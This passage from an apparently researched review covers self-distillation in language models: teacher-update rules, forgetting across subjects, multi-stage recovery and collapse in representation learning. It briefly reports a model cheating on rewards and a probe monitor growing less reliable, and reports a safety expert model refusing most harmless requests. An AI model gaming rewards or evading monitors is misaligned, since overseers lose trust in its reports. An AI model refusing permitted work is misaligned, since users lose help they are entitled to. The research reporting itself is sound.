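When answers were limited to between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the trained models matched or beat the originals. They did worse than the originals at limits of 32,000 tokens and above, where the original models gain most from thinking longer. Training had cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, but a control with the same cut-off suggests that the drop came from giving the teacher the solutions. Qwen3-1.7B's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learnt from the larger Qwen3-8B without solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher had them. Giving a teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution.

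The solution also changes which steps the teacher favours. Kaur and colleagues counted forks, positions where no single continuation dominates, in mathematics. With a full solution in the prompt, the typical share of forks fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, but stayed near 6% for a version that doesn't think first. In one rollout that reached the right answer, the word "but" began a self-correction, and the teacher gave it a log ratio of −12.7. Training therefore pushed strongly against that step, even though it had done no harm.

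Even so, the drop in words of doubt may be more a symptom of the problem than its cause. The average answer contained 23.5 fewer backtracking words such as "wait", mostly because answers were shorter. The rate of these words fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes the lower accuracy.

### Forgetting over several subjects

The claims of reduced forgetting face their hardest test in Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, for 50 steps each (20 for programming). The teacher's weights stayed fixed in the runs shown below. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the average over ten tests fell to almost zero by the third subject, though leaving a random 75% of the tokens out of the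 loss kept it at 23.5%. The table gives accuracy in per cent after each stage, with AIME 2024 and 2025 combined:

| Latest subject | AIME, SDPO | AIME, GRPO | Tool use, SDPO | Tool use, GRPO | Ten tests, SDPO | Ten tests, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.71 | 32.71 | 48.90 | 48.90 | 61.60 | 61.60 |
| Mathematics | 56.42 | 44.67 | 52.06 | 50.48 | 64.26 | 64.47 |
| Science | 49.29 | 54.88 | 48.49 | 52.06 | 66.97 | 66.89 |
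| Tool use | 41.13 | 56.21 | 37.35 | 58.71 | 59.00 | 69.12 |
| Programming | 34.38 | 57.29 | 9.93 | 57.72 | 52.55 | 69.90 |

SDPO gained more than GRPO on AIME at first but then lost nearly all of that gain, while GRPO kept improving. Some of SDPO's decline is a failure to learn rather than forgetting, because its tool-use score fell by 11 points while it was being trained on tool use.

The AIME column probably measures answer length as well as mathematical ability. Before training, the model scored 32.71% here but about 80% in Kaur and colleagues' tests. A tighter limit on answer length here would explain the gap by cutting off many of the original model's answers. It would also explain why SDPO training on science, tool use or programming alone raised AIME scores to between 48% and 56%, if that training made answers short enough to finish. The fall in the ten-test average is therefore better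 evidence of harm than the AIME scores.

Other models showed the same contrast. An Olmo 3 thinking model went from an average of 46.0% to 45.6% with SDPO and to 59.9% with GRPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which doesn't think before answering, went from 51.6% to 11.6% over three subjects with SDPO, to 71.8% with GRPO, and to zero with ordinary fine-tuning.

That last result helps reconcile the studies, which measured forgetting under different conditions:

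| Study | Baseline | Main model | Training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Three skills in turn | Much better than baseline |
| Hübotter and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3-8B | One set of 131 programming problems | Slightly better |
| Wang and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Four subjects in turn | Much worse |

Self-distillation can cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning and still cause more than GRPO. Wang and colleagues found SDPO and GRPO nearly level on average after one subject, and the large gap opened only at the third. It is still unclear why SDFT held up over three skills. SDFT used expert demonstrations and a model that doesn't think before answering. The lack of thinking doesn't seem enough to explain the result, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct doesn't think first either, and SDPO damaged it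 in the first stage. Running SDFT and GRPO on the same sequence of subjects would help show whether the demonstrations make the difference.

The settings also favoured GRPO in one respect. SDPO used ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many questions per step, so it had more opportunity to move away from the original model. Kim and colleagues found that a lower learning rate only delayed the damage in mathematics, but they didn't test training on one subject after another.

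Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the teacher itself to make the student drift more than necessary. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to a correct answer with careful checks, 0.1 to a terse correct answer and 0.6 to a wrong one. The smallest change that makes it right 80% of the time doubles the probability of each correct answer, giving 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with a KL divergence of 0.33 from the original. A teacher with a terse solution in its prompt might instead lead the student to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The student would still be right 80% of the time, but the divergence would be 1.03.

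According to the paper's theorem, the excess, 0.70 here, equals the KL divergence from the teacher's result to the result with the smallest change. A reward for correctness doesn't favour one correct answer over another, so it doesn't inherently cause this extra drift. However, the theorem compares SDPO with an ideal that GRPO only approximates, and the link from drift to forgetting is an assumption based on earlier experiments.

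### Limiting what the teacher passes on

Asking the teacher to express more doubt helps only slightly. When Kim and colleagues added this instruction to the prompt containing the solution, the teacher's words of doubt rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, far below the 182.5 the model used without the solution. Students trained this way did a little better but still lost much of their accuracy.

A more precise approach limits the teacher's influence on each token. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, replace the teacher's probabilities with a compromise:

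target ∝ student^(1−λ) × teacher^λ

The target is the teacher's distribution when λ = 1, as in SDFT, and the student's when λ = 0. In the Python example, λ = 0.5 gives "n + 1" a target of 0.29 and "n" a target of 0.71, instead of 0.1 and 0.9. The method sets a minimum for the log ratio of teacher to student probability, averaged over the target, and at each token it uses the λ that just reaches this minimum. A second term in the loss penalises drift from the original model.

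iSDFT beat SDFT in seven of eight pairings of a model with a new task and tied in the other. It kept 73% of scores on older abilities within 0.5 points of the original model's, compared with 52% for the strongest alternative. Each pairing involved only one new task, which is a much milder test than learning four subjects in a row.

Jin and colleagues give less weight to tokens whose scores look unreliable. They score each answer with three additional prompts, each containing a different solved example, and measure how much each token's log probability varies between them. A token with scaled variance d gets the weight 1/(1 + γd), so with γ = 1, a token with d = 3 counts a quarter as much as one with d = 0. On six tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.9% before training, 70.1% with SDFT and 72.2% with this weighting. Combining the weighting with four other controls gave 73.3%. The method can't detect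 a bias that all the prompts share. This model also doesn't produce a long reasoning trace before it answers, so the result is weak evidence about the losses in long reasoning.

Wang and colleagues found a simpler partial remedy, which was to average the model's weights from before and after mathematics training. This kept most of the gain on AIME (51.67%, compared with 56.42% without averaging) and raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 58.72% to 62.25%, close to the original 62.94%. They didn't report whether averaging prevents the decline over several subjects.

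The effect also depends on which part of the answer the teacher scores. Wang and colleagues left the thinking out of the loss in their main SDPO runs. When they included it, AIME accuracy after mathematics training fell from 56.42% to 38.13%, but accuracy on a separate tool-use test after tool-use training rose from 76.04% to 80.62%. Tool-use reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, so the teacher's scores are probably more reliable there. Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off and tested it with thinking on. Its average score stayed at 59%, so this avoided the harm but brought no improvement.

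## Which earlier version of the model should be the teacher?

An informed teacher, which sees extra information, can use the model's original weights, its current ones or something in between. A teacher that follows the student closely tends to destabilise training, while one that never changes limits how far the student can improve. No update rule has worked best in every experiment, but in the most detailed comparison the best scores came from copying the student's weights into the teacher only after the student had measurably improved. Some developers also use checkpoints from earlier training stages as teachers, to restore skills that later stages have eroded. This can recover most of the lost performance, but it can also bring back the earlier checkpoints' faults.

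### From averaged predictions to averaged weights

Researchers first used earlier versions of a network as teachers so that it could learn from unlabelled images. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016), Laine and Aila kept a running average, Z, of the network's predictions for each image. After each epoch, they updated Z to 0.6Z + 0.4z, where z is the latest prediction. Because Z starts at zero, they divided it by 1 − 0.6^t after t epochs to get the next target. If the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 in the first three epochs, the next target is 0.72.

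Temporal ensembling updates its targets only once per epoch, which is slow on a large dataset. Mean Teacher (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) instead uses an average of the network's weights as the teacher and updates it after every training step. On photographs of house numbers, it reached an error of 4.35% with 250 labels, lower than temporal ensembling reached with 1,000. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) applied a simpler version to ordinary labelled data, blending the true label with the network's prediction from the previous epoch. The prediction's share of the target grows during training.

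All three methods also train on true labels, which limits how far the network and its targets can drift together. In on-policy self-distillation, the student gets outside information only through the teacher's prompt, so the choice of teacher weights matters more.

### Four ways to update the teacher

Let θ be the student's current weights and φ the teacher's. The table gives four update rules, with the results of an invented example in the last column.

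| Teacher | Update after each step | Student's position after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | φ keeps the original weights | 1.0 |
| Current student | φ ← θ | 30.0 |
| EMA with rate α | φ ← (1 − α)φ + αθ | 9.3 (α = 0.04) |
| Periodic copy | φ ← θ every M steps, otherwise no change | 6.0 (M = 50) |

The example replaces billions of weights with a single number. Student and teacher both start at 0, and the extra information in the prompt puts the target 1 above the teacher's position. Each step moves the student a tenth of the remaining distance to the target. If the teacher is frozen, the target stays at 1 and the student converges to it. Every update to the teacher moves the target further away.

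A frozen teacher lets the student make the shift only once, which limits the gain if the shift is an improvement. Updating the teacher allows further gains, but each update also adds more of any side effect, such as the short, confident style of a teacher that is given the solution.

### Same average age, different risks

*When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares an EMA teacher with one copied from the student every M steps, where both have the same average age. The copied teacher's weights are between 0 and M − 1 steps old, or (M − 1)/2 on average. In an EMA teacher with rate α, the student from k steps ago has a share of α(1 − α)^k, so the average age is (1 − α)/α. For example, copying every 50 steps gives an average age of 24.5 steps, and an EMA rate of 0.04 gives 24.

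Suppose the student develops a fault that lasts ten steps. If the teacher is a copy of the student, replaced every 50 steps, there is a four in five chance that no copy is made during the fault and the teacher is unaffected. Otherwise, the teacher is a copy of the faulty student for the next 50 steps. An EMA teacher always includes the faulty versions in its average. They make up 34% of it at the end of the ten steps and about 4% after another 50 steps.

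The total exposure over time, averaged over when the fault occurs, is the same for both methods and equals ten steps with a fully faulty teacher. With copying, the teacher is rarely faulty, but when it is, it is fully faulty. This calculation also assumes that the student recovers regardless of the teacher, but a faulty teacher may prevent the recovery.

### What happened over 300 steps

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on 210 others. As in SDPO, the teacher's prompt contained a correct rollout by the student when one was available. The table shows test accuracy. The 300-step runs were separate from the 100-step ones.

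| Teacher | After 100 steps | Best in 300 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every 2 steps | 0.225 | – | – |
| Copy every 3 to 20 steps (six runs) | 0.596 to 0.673 | – | – |
| Copy every 50 steps | 0.755 | 0.744 | 0.000 |
| EMA, rate 0.1 | 0.645 | – | – |
| EMA, rate 0.04 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Frozen | 0.697 | 0.738 | 0.725 |
| Copy only after progress | – | 0.809 | 0.806 |

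Copying at every step failed almost at once. Average answers passed 8,000 tokens by step 10, and the researchers stopped the run at step 16. With a copy every two steps, the average length jumped from about 2,600 tokens to 6,700 between steps 87 and 88 and stayed near the limit of 8,192. An answer that hits the limit before naming an option scores zero, which probably explains why the final score is below 0.25, the expected score from guessing among four options. Guo and colleagues call this failure reference collapse. The teacher moves with the student, so it no longer pulls the student back towards earlier behaviour.

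The run with a copy every 50 steps failed much later and more suddenly. At step 150, the teacher received a copy of the student while the student's entropy was unusually high, about 0.98. The score still reached its peak at step 187, but two steps later it was zero and the model was producing repetitive text. The next scheduled copies then replaced the teacher with the broken student.

A control run supports the view that the later copies caused the collapse. Guo and colleagues took the teacher that the collapsed run was using at step 100 and kept it frozen until step 300. The student didn't collapse and finished at 0.765. Copying every 50 steps led to collapse with all three random seeds in both chemistry and biology.

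The EMA teacher never caused a collapse, but the student's entropy climbed from about 0.7 to 3.0, and its score fell from a peak of 0.798 to 0.713. Each step added a little of the student's drift to the teacher, which then supplied the student's training targets.

Guo and colleagues conclude that keeping the teacher fixed between updates stabilises training, whatever the teacher's average age. The 100-step results support this only weakly. Copying every 20 steps keeps the teacher fixed for longer than copying every 3, but it scored lower. A frozen teacher scored higher than every copying interval except 50 steps, which allows only one copy before the end of a 100-step run.

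### Copying after verified progress

The method that scored 0.806 checks every five steps whether to copy the student into the teacher. It copies only if three conditions hold:

1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last copy.
2. The average training reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last copy.
3. The longest answer in those five steps is at most 3.2 times the average length.

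The second condition brings in outside information, because the reward comes from an answer key. It also limits the number of copies to 19, however long training lasts, because the reward can't exceed 1 and has to rise by more than 0.05 each time. The chemistry run had three copies, at steps 45, 85 and 130. After that, the reward never met the next threshold, so the teacher stayed frozen for the last 170 steps while test accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806.

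The reward condition mattered most. Without it, the method made six copies and the student collapsed at step 218. Without the minimum gap, it made twelve copies and the final score was 0.731. Without the length condition, the score was 0.771.

The same settings gave the best final score on three other tasks. In tool use, the method scored 0.536, compared with 0.481 for EMA and 0.467 for copying every 50 steps. In physics, the scores were 0.703, 0.660 and 0.670 respectively. In biology, where the test had only 50 questions, the method averaged 0.482 over three seeds, compared with 0.471 for EMA. The advantage also depends partly on when training stops. In chemistry, EMA's best checkpoint scored only about one point below the new method's best, so a developer who saved checkpoints and chose among them on held-out questions might lose little by using EMA.

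### Why the ablations disagree

Shenfeld and colleagues found that an EMA teacher worked better than a frozen one in SDFT, which puts an expert demonstration in the teacher's prompt. The frozen teacher was stable but didn't reflect what the student had learnt. Using the current student as the teacher made training diverge, which they attribute to the loop amplifying small random changes in token probabilities.

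Kim and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. SDPO normally updates the teacher at an EMA rate of 0.05, but a frozen teacher gave better results. With the moving teacher, answers shortened faster and accuracy fell further. They argue that training makes the student more confident, and a teacher updated from that student then sets even more confident targets.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of how recent a teacher is from the effect of how often it changes. They compared an EMA teacher that moved 5% of the way to the student at every step with a teacher that moved 40% of the way every ten steps and stayed still in between. They chose 40% because ten updates of 5% close 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% of the gap to a student that stays still. The scores below are percentages after mathematics training, and the ages are what each rule would give in a long run.

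| Teacher | Average age in steps | AIME | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 32.71 | 67.43 |
| Frozen | keeps growing | 56.42 | 71.88 |
| EMA, rate 5% | 19 | 34.38 | 65.34 |
| 40% of the way every 10 steps | 19.5 | 55.00 | 71.84 |
| Full copy every 10 steps | 4.5 | 57.50 | 72.94 |

Holding the teacher fixed between updates removed the harm done by the fast EMA, but with partial copies the result only matched that of a frozen teacher. The full copy did about one point better. It was the most recent teacher, so age doesn't explain the ranking. The one-number example doesn't explain it either, because there full copies every ten steps would move the student further than the EMA does. AIME accounts for 4.1 of the 6.5 points between the matched teachers, and AIME scores in these experiments probably depend partly on answer length. The remaining difference comes mostly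 from three of the other four tests.

The task explains some of the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested on one subject at a time, the 5% EMA teacher did better than the frozen one in science (72.3% vs. 69.5%), but worse in tool use (52.8% vs. 55.5%) and programming (62.1% vs. 64.2%). The task can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the SDFT experiments covered both science and tool use.

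The length of training can also reverse the ranking. In the chemistry experiments, EMA was ahead of the frozen teacher after 100 steps and reached a much higher peak, but was slightly behind after 300. A short ablation would therefore favour EMA, even though a longer one might not. A moving teacher can also fail early, as the fast EMA in mathematics did within 50 steps.

The update rate also matters. Kim and colleagues tested only one rate, 5%, against a frozen teacher. Wang and colleagues tried several rates in mathematics and found that 1% gave the best overall results and 5% the worst. After 50 steps, a teacher updated at 5% takes only 8% of its weight from the original model, while one updated at 1% takes 61%. The best EMA teacher in mathematics was therefore still mostly the original model.

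The teacher's extra information may be another cause. SDFT uses fixed expert demonstrations. In SDPO, the prompt contains the student's own correct rollouts, so the student's habits can affect the teacher through the prompt as well as the weights, and even a frozen teacher's targets change. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a frozen teacher, answers became much shorter and then slightly longer again. They suggest that the shorter solutions gave the teacher less information and so made it less confident. This difference in information could explain why a moving teacher is safer in SDFT than in SDPO, but the ablations don't vary the information and the update rule together. Training the same model with each kind of information, once with a frozen teacher and once with a moving one, would test this.

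Another approach is to limit what a bad teacher can do. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *VISD*, use an EMA teacher to train a model that answers questions about videos, but the reward decides whether a rollout becomes more or less probable. The teacher only adjusts how much each token counts:

token advantage = rollout advantage × [(1 − λ) + λm]

Here m is above 1 for tokens that should count more and below 1 for tokens that should count less, and λ shrinks during training. If λ is 0.5 and m is kept between 0.8 and 1.2, the teacher can change an advantage by at most 10% and can't reverse its sign.

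### Teachers from earlier training stages

The methods described so far take the teacher from a single training run. Developers of large models often train in several stages, and each stage can erode skills learned in earlier ones. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a final stage meant to restore those skills. GLM-5 first went through fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. In the last stage, the final checkpoints of earlier stages act as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set.

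The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that prompt scores every token:

advantage = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

As in SDPO, this log ratio replaces GRPO's group-based advantage. But the teacher here receives no extra information, so any difference between its predictions and the student's comes from its weights. The method doesn't compare rollouts with one another, so it needs only one per prompt, whereas GLM-5's reasoning stage used 32. The description of this stage gives no scores from before and after it, so we can't tell from it how much the model recovered.

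*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) provides that comparison on a much smaller scale. Qiu taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model logic, mathematics, programming, safety and instruction following, one after another. Each field had its own expert, a public model trained from the same starting model. Qiu compared a GLM-5-style recovery stage with replay, in which each stage after the first also included prompts from earlier fields. The teacher for those prompts was the student as it was at the end of the previous stage.

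| Method | Teachers for earlier fields | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 35.7 |
| One field after another | None | 42.9 |
| The same, with a recovery stage at the end | One checkpoint from each stage | 48.6 |
| Replay, 7 steps per stage | Previous student | 46.7 |
| Replay, 7 steps per earlier field in each stage | Previous student | 49.0 |
| All five fields together | All five experts | 49.0 |

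The heavier replay and the recovery stage performed equally well, and this held when Qiu repeated the training and when recovery got as many steps as replay. This is somewhat surprising, because the previous student can pass on only what it still retains of an earlier field. Replay doesn't require storing a checkpoint from every stage, but the number of steps it needs grows faster. With seven steps per earlier field, K stages need 7K(K − 1)/2 replay steps, which is 70 for five stages and 315 for ten. The recovery stage needs 7K steps, which is 35 for five stages and 70 for ten.

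Both methods also brought back the safety expert's tendency to refuse harmless requests. The expert complied with only 25% of the safe prompts in one test, compared with 89% for the starting model. After recovery or heavier replay, the student complied with between 16% and 27%. When Qiu changed the safety score to give equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the lighter replay had the highest average, at 48.5, compared with 47.5 for the heavier replay and 46.9 for recovery.

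Merging the experts' weights without further training scored 52.3, higher than any of these methods. The conditions favoured merging, because each expert's weights differed from the starting model's by at most 0.5%. Merging the experts one at a time scored 50.4, but the resulting model responded safely to only 20% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 91% for the heavier replay.

Matching a teacher on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee that a student keeps its other abilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, used reinforcement learning to turn Qwen3-8B into three specialists, each trained on a different set of mathematics problems. They then distilled each specialist into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. These teachers were trained in parallel, while GLM-5's are successive checkpoints, but the students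 learn from them in the same way.

On two easier tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' average score. On three harder ones, they averaged 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B, while the teachers were 11.4 points below it. Some loss on the harder tests was inevitable, because a test counted as familiar only if all three specialists stayed above 97% of the original model's score on it. The results with Qwen3-32B as the teacher are better evidence, because it generally did better than the original 8B model. Students that learnt from it on the same narrow problem sets still ended 3.0 points below the original 8B model on the harder tests.

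Broader training data helped. When a tenth of the prompts came from a more varied set of problems, the student of Qwen3-32B beat the original model on all five tests, although on two of them a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. Skills learnt separately didn't always combine. A student that improved at both programming and long documents still scored 44% on programming questions about long documents, the same as before training, while its two teachers scored 50% and 58%.

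The original model can also serve as a second teacher. Wang, Zhou and colleagues kept a specialist as the student's teacher for school mathematics and added programming prompts on which the student had to match the original Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, above the original model's 65.8%, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by only 0.2 points. However, the AIME gain is equivalent to two of the test's 30 problems, and only five of the eight scores outside the training field improved.

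## Can internal representations serve as targets or rewards?

A network can learn useful features by predicting its own representations instead of labels. Giving every input the same representation would minimize the training loss, so these methods need a safeguard against it, and several work well. Language models can also learn from their own later layers or extra passes, with gains of a few points in comparisons using similar compute. In a recent test, rewards from a probe on the model's activations nearly eliminated cheating and raised honest performance, but the probe was a less reliable monitor afterward.

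### Predicting a vector instead of a label

The teachers in the last three sections mostly supplied probabilities. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (BYOL), used the teacher's vector of activations as the target instead. Each step starts with two views of one photograph, such as two random crops with altered colours. The student turns the first view into a vector f₁, and the teacher turns the second into f₂. A small extra network, the predictor P, then tries to get from f₁ to f₂. In its simplest form, the loss is

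loss = ½‖P(f₁) − f₂‖²

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and the student trains without labels. A simple classifier trained on the finished representations reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

*data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to speech, images and text. The student receives an input with parts hidden, while the teacher receives all of it. The student's target at each position is the average of the teacher's last few layers. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) also predict the representation of a full input from a partial one. *MJEPA* (2026) explains that JEPAs can ignore irrelevant detail because they don't have to reconstruct pixels.

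All these methods share a trivial solution. If the student, predictor and teacher output (1, 0, 0) for every photograph, the loss is zero but the vectors contain no information, a failure called representation collapse. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduces SimSiam, which uses the current student as the teacher and treats the teacher's vector as a constant when computing gradients (a stop-gradient). SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet with the stop-gradient. Without it, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

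### How a dimension survives or dies

The stop-gradient doesn't remove the trivial solution, so it is not obvious why training avoids it. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) offers an explanation based on linear networks, where each dimension of the representation can be followed separately.

Take a single dimension. The input has variance 1, and each view adds independent noise, also of variance 1. The student multiplies its view by w and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The teacher is a current copy of the student. If gradients flow through both student and teacher, the expected loss is

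w²(1 − p + p²)

The bracket is always positive, so shrinking w always lowers the loss, and the representation goes to zero. With the stop-gradient, w instead changes at the rate

p·w·(1 − 2p)

It grows as long as p is between 0 and ½. Removing the predictor is the same as setting p = 1, which makes the rate −w, so the representation shrinks to zero again. Both parts are therefore necessary in this model, as they are in practice.

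The predictor learns too. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at a rate η, gradually ties the size of w to that of p. If both learn at the same speed, p then follows

rate of change of p = p²(1 − 2p) − ηp

With η = 0.08, the rate is zero at p = 0, 0.1 and 0.4. A dimension that starts below 0.1 decays to zero, and one that starts above it settles at 0.4. If η exceeds 0.125, every dimension decays to zero.

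A real representation has many dimensions, so some can grow while others shrink to zero, a partial failure called dimensional collapse. Tian and colleagues saw it when they trained BYOL on STL-10, a set of small photographs. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) found it even with a loss that explicitly pushes different images apart. The network's vectors had 128 numbers but did not vary in all 128 directions. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the number of directions in use is a good guide to how well a representation will work on later tasks.

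The same analysis helps explain why these methods are sensitive to their settings. Some weight decay helps because it makes the student grow along with the predictor. On STL-10, removing weight decay cut accuracy from 74.5% to 70.6%. A predictor that learns faster makes collapse less likely, but one that learns too fast leaves the student little to learn. Replacing the predictor with the mathematically optimal one at every step gave only 40.7% accuracy.

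Tian and colleagues also used the theory to set a linear predictor directly from the variance of the representation in each direction. This predictor reached 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for a linear predictor trained by gradient steps and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to JEPAs. For each dimension, it divides the term that makes the dimension grow (the drive) by the term that makes it shrink (the decay). In the example above, with p held fixed and no weight decay, the drive is p and the decay is 2p², so the ratio is 1/(2p). At p = 0.25 the ratio is 2 and the dimension grows, while at p = 1 the ratio is 0.5 and the dimension collapses. Large starting weights in the predictor therefore encourage collapse. Hiding too much of the input also encourages it.

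They tested this on three tabular datasets. The number of dimensions that started with a ratio above 1 predicted the final effective rank, a measure of how many directions a representation uses, with correlations of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.62. In this analysis, the teacher's averaging rate affects only how fast a dimension grows or collapses. But a slowly changing teacher raised BYOL's accuracy on STL-10 from 66.0% to 78.9% with a two-layer predictor, so the benefit presumably comes from something the linear model leaves out.

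A low loss is not evidence that training has worked. In one group of runs, a standard predictor finished with a loss of 0.000, an effective rank of 4.2 and an accuracy of 28.2%. A predictor initialized to pass its input through almost unchanged finished with a higher loss (0.457), but its effective rank (12.5) and accuracy (43.3%) were also higher.

### Penalising a lack of variety

Another approach is to penalise collapse. VICReg, an earlier method, adds one penalty when a dimension varies too little across a batch and another when two dimensions carry the same information. A constant output has no variance, so it no longer minimises the loss.

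*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) goes further by specifying the whole distribution of the vectors. Its penalty, SIGReg, pushes them towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. As *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) explains, a distribution is fully determined by its projections onto all lines, so SIGReg checks a random sample of these projections. The method needs no stop-gradient or separate teacher. Balestriero and LeCun tested it on more than 60 architectures with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

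De Melo Costa and colleagues compared the penalty with their modified predictor on ImageNet. All four versions trained for 30 epochs with five random seeds each:

| Method | Accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Standard image JEPA | 25.2% | 107 |
| With SIGReg | 29.2% | 186 |
| With the modified predictor | 31.7% | 189 |
| With both | 32.2% | 207 |

These were short runs, and the modified predictor's lead over the standard one shrank when training lasted three times as long. SIGReg and the predictor produced representations of nearly the same rank but differed by 2.5 points in accuracy, so variety alone doesn't make a representation useful.

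Two papers from November 2026 found gaps between theory and practice for the penalty in *LeJEPA*, which the paper presents as eliminating collapse by design. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that apply the penalty after a projector, a small network on top of the encoder. The encoder can collapse even when the projector's output is well spread, and this happened with five of ten random seeds. Adding a constraint that acts on the encoder when its vectors vary too little prevented every collapse.

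*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that SIGReg doesn't reach its target, an isotropic Gaussian. In that distribution a vector's length is independent of its direction, but the prediction loss makes the two dependent. The paper's replacement for SIGReg controls lengths and directions separately without requiring them to be independent. On ImageNet it matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs.

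A well-spread representation can also lack useful information. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that a model of a robot's surroundings may keep plenty of variance overall while losing information about how actions change the scene.

### Later layers and cleaner inputs as teachers

In language models, one part of a network can teach another. Kouzelis, Gidaris and Komodakis (2026), in *Self-Regularized Flow Language Models*, did this with flow language models, which start from random noise and gradually turn every position of a text into a token. During training, the model receives a mixture of the true text x and noise e:

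input = s·x + (1 − s)·e

The student might receive text at s = 0.3 while the teacher, a moving average of the student, receives the same text and the same noise, but at s = 0.7. The teacher has the easier problem, so its activations contain information that the student has yet to recover. In one version, the second of the student's twelve layers learns to match the teacher's tenth layer. In another, it learns to predict the teacher's output probabilities. Training still includes the ordinary loss on the true tokens, which should also guard against collapse, because that loss would rise if the early layers stopped carrying information.

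The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K word problems after 250,000 training steps:

| Added target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Teacher's output, for the student's output | 20.2% |
| Teacher's layer 10, for the student's layer 2 | 22.3% |
| Teacher's output, for the student's layer 2 | 22.8% |

The teacher makes each step about 30% slower, so a fair comparison gives the ordinary model more steps. In a separate evaluation with faster text generation, the layer-matching model reached 16.2% accuracy after 140,000 steps, while the ordinary model needed 250,000. Allowing for the slower steps, the layer-matching model was 1.4 times as fast. It would complete about 192,000 steps in the time the ordinary model took for its full run. Since its accuracy rose to 20.8% by 250,000 steps, its gain over the ordinary model at equal training time is probably around two points.

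On general web text, the speed-up was 7.7 times, measured by how closely generated text resembled human writing. This figure is less informative because it compares 100,000 steps with a million. If the ordinary model had almost stopped improving long before the end of training, even a small gain in quality would look like a large saving in time.

Training the second layer to match the tenth worked best, and the reverse worked worst. When the teacher's input was usually free of noise, its output probabilities were close to certainty and added nothing beyond the true tokens, but its hidden layers were still useful targets.

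### Looped models and their extra passes

A looped language model sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before predicting each token. More passes usually give better answers, so the model run with many passes could teach the same model run with few.

Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026), in *Learning from Recurrence*, converted a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, so that its middle four layers could run repeatedly. The model then answered 50,000 mathematics questions using four passes. Without checking the answers, they trained the repeated block to reproduce them in a single pass. These are the GSM8K scores in per cent:

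| Model | One pass | Four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same pretraining data | 44.1 | – |
| Looped model before self-training | 40.9 | 56.2 |
| Trained on its own one-pass answers | 38.1 | 59.3 |
| Trained on its own four-pass answers | 48.5 | 62.7 |
| The same answers, training through all four passes | 37.8 | 56.9 |

About half of the 6.5-point gain at four passes also appeared when the teacher used only one pass, so the teacher's extra passes account for the other half. The new block learnt in a single pass but also improved later passes. Using it only in passes two to four gave 62.5%, compared with 56.3% when using it only in the first.

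The comparison with the ordinary model does not hold compute equal, because four passes run 28 layers per token instead of 16. A better test gave several training methods the same 1,024 questions and roughly the same compute. The looped model started at 56.2% and reached 60.5% with this method and 58.3% with the best alternative form of distillation. Training on human solutions did not improve it. On GSM1K, a separate set of similar problems, the method's gain was only 0.4 points with the 1,024 questions, but 3.2 points with the 50,000 questions.

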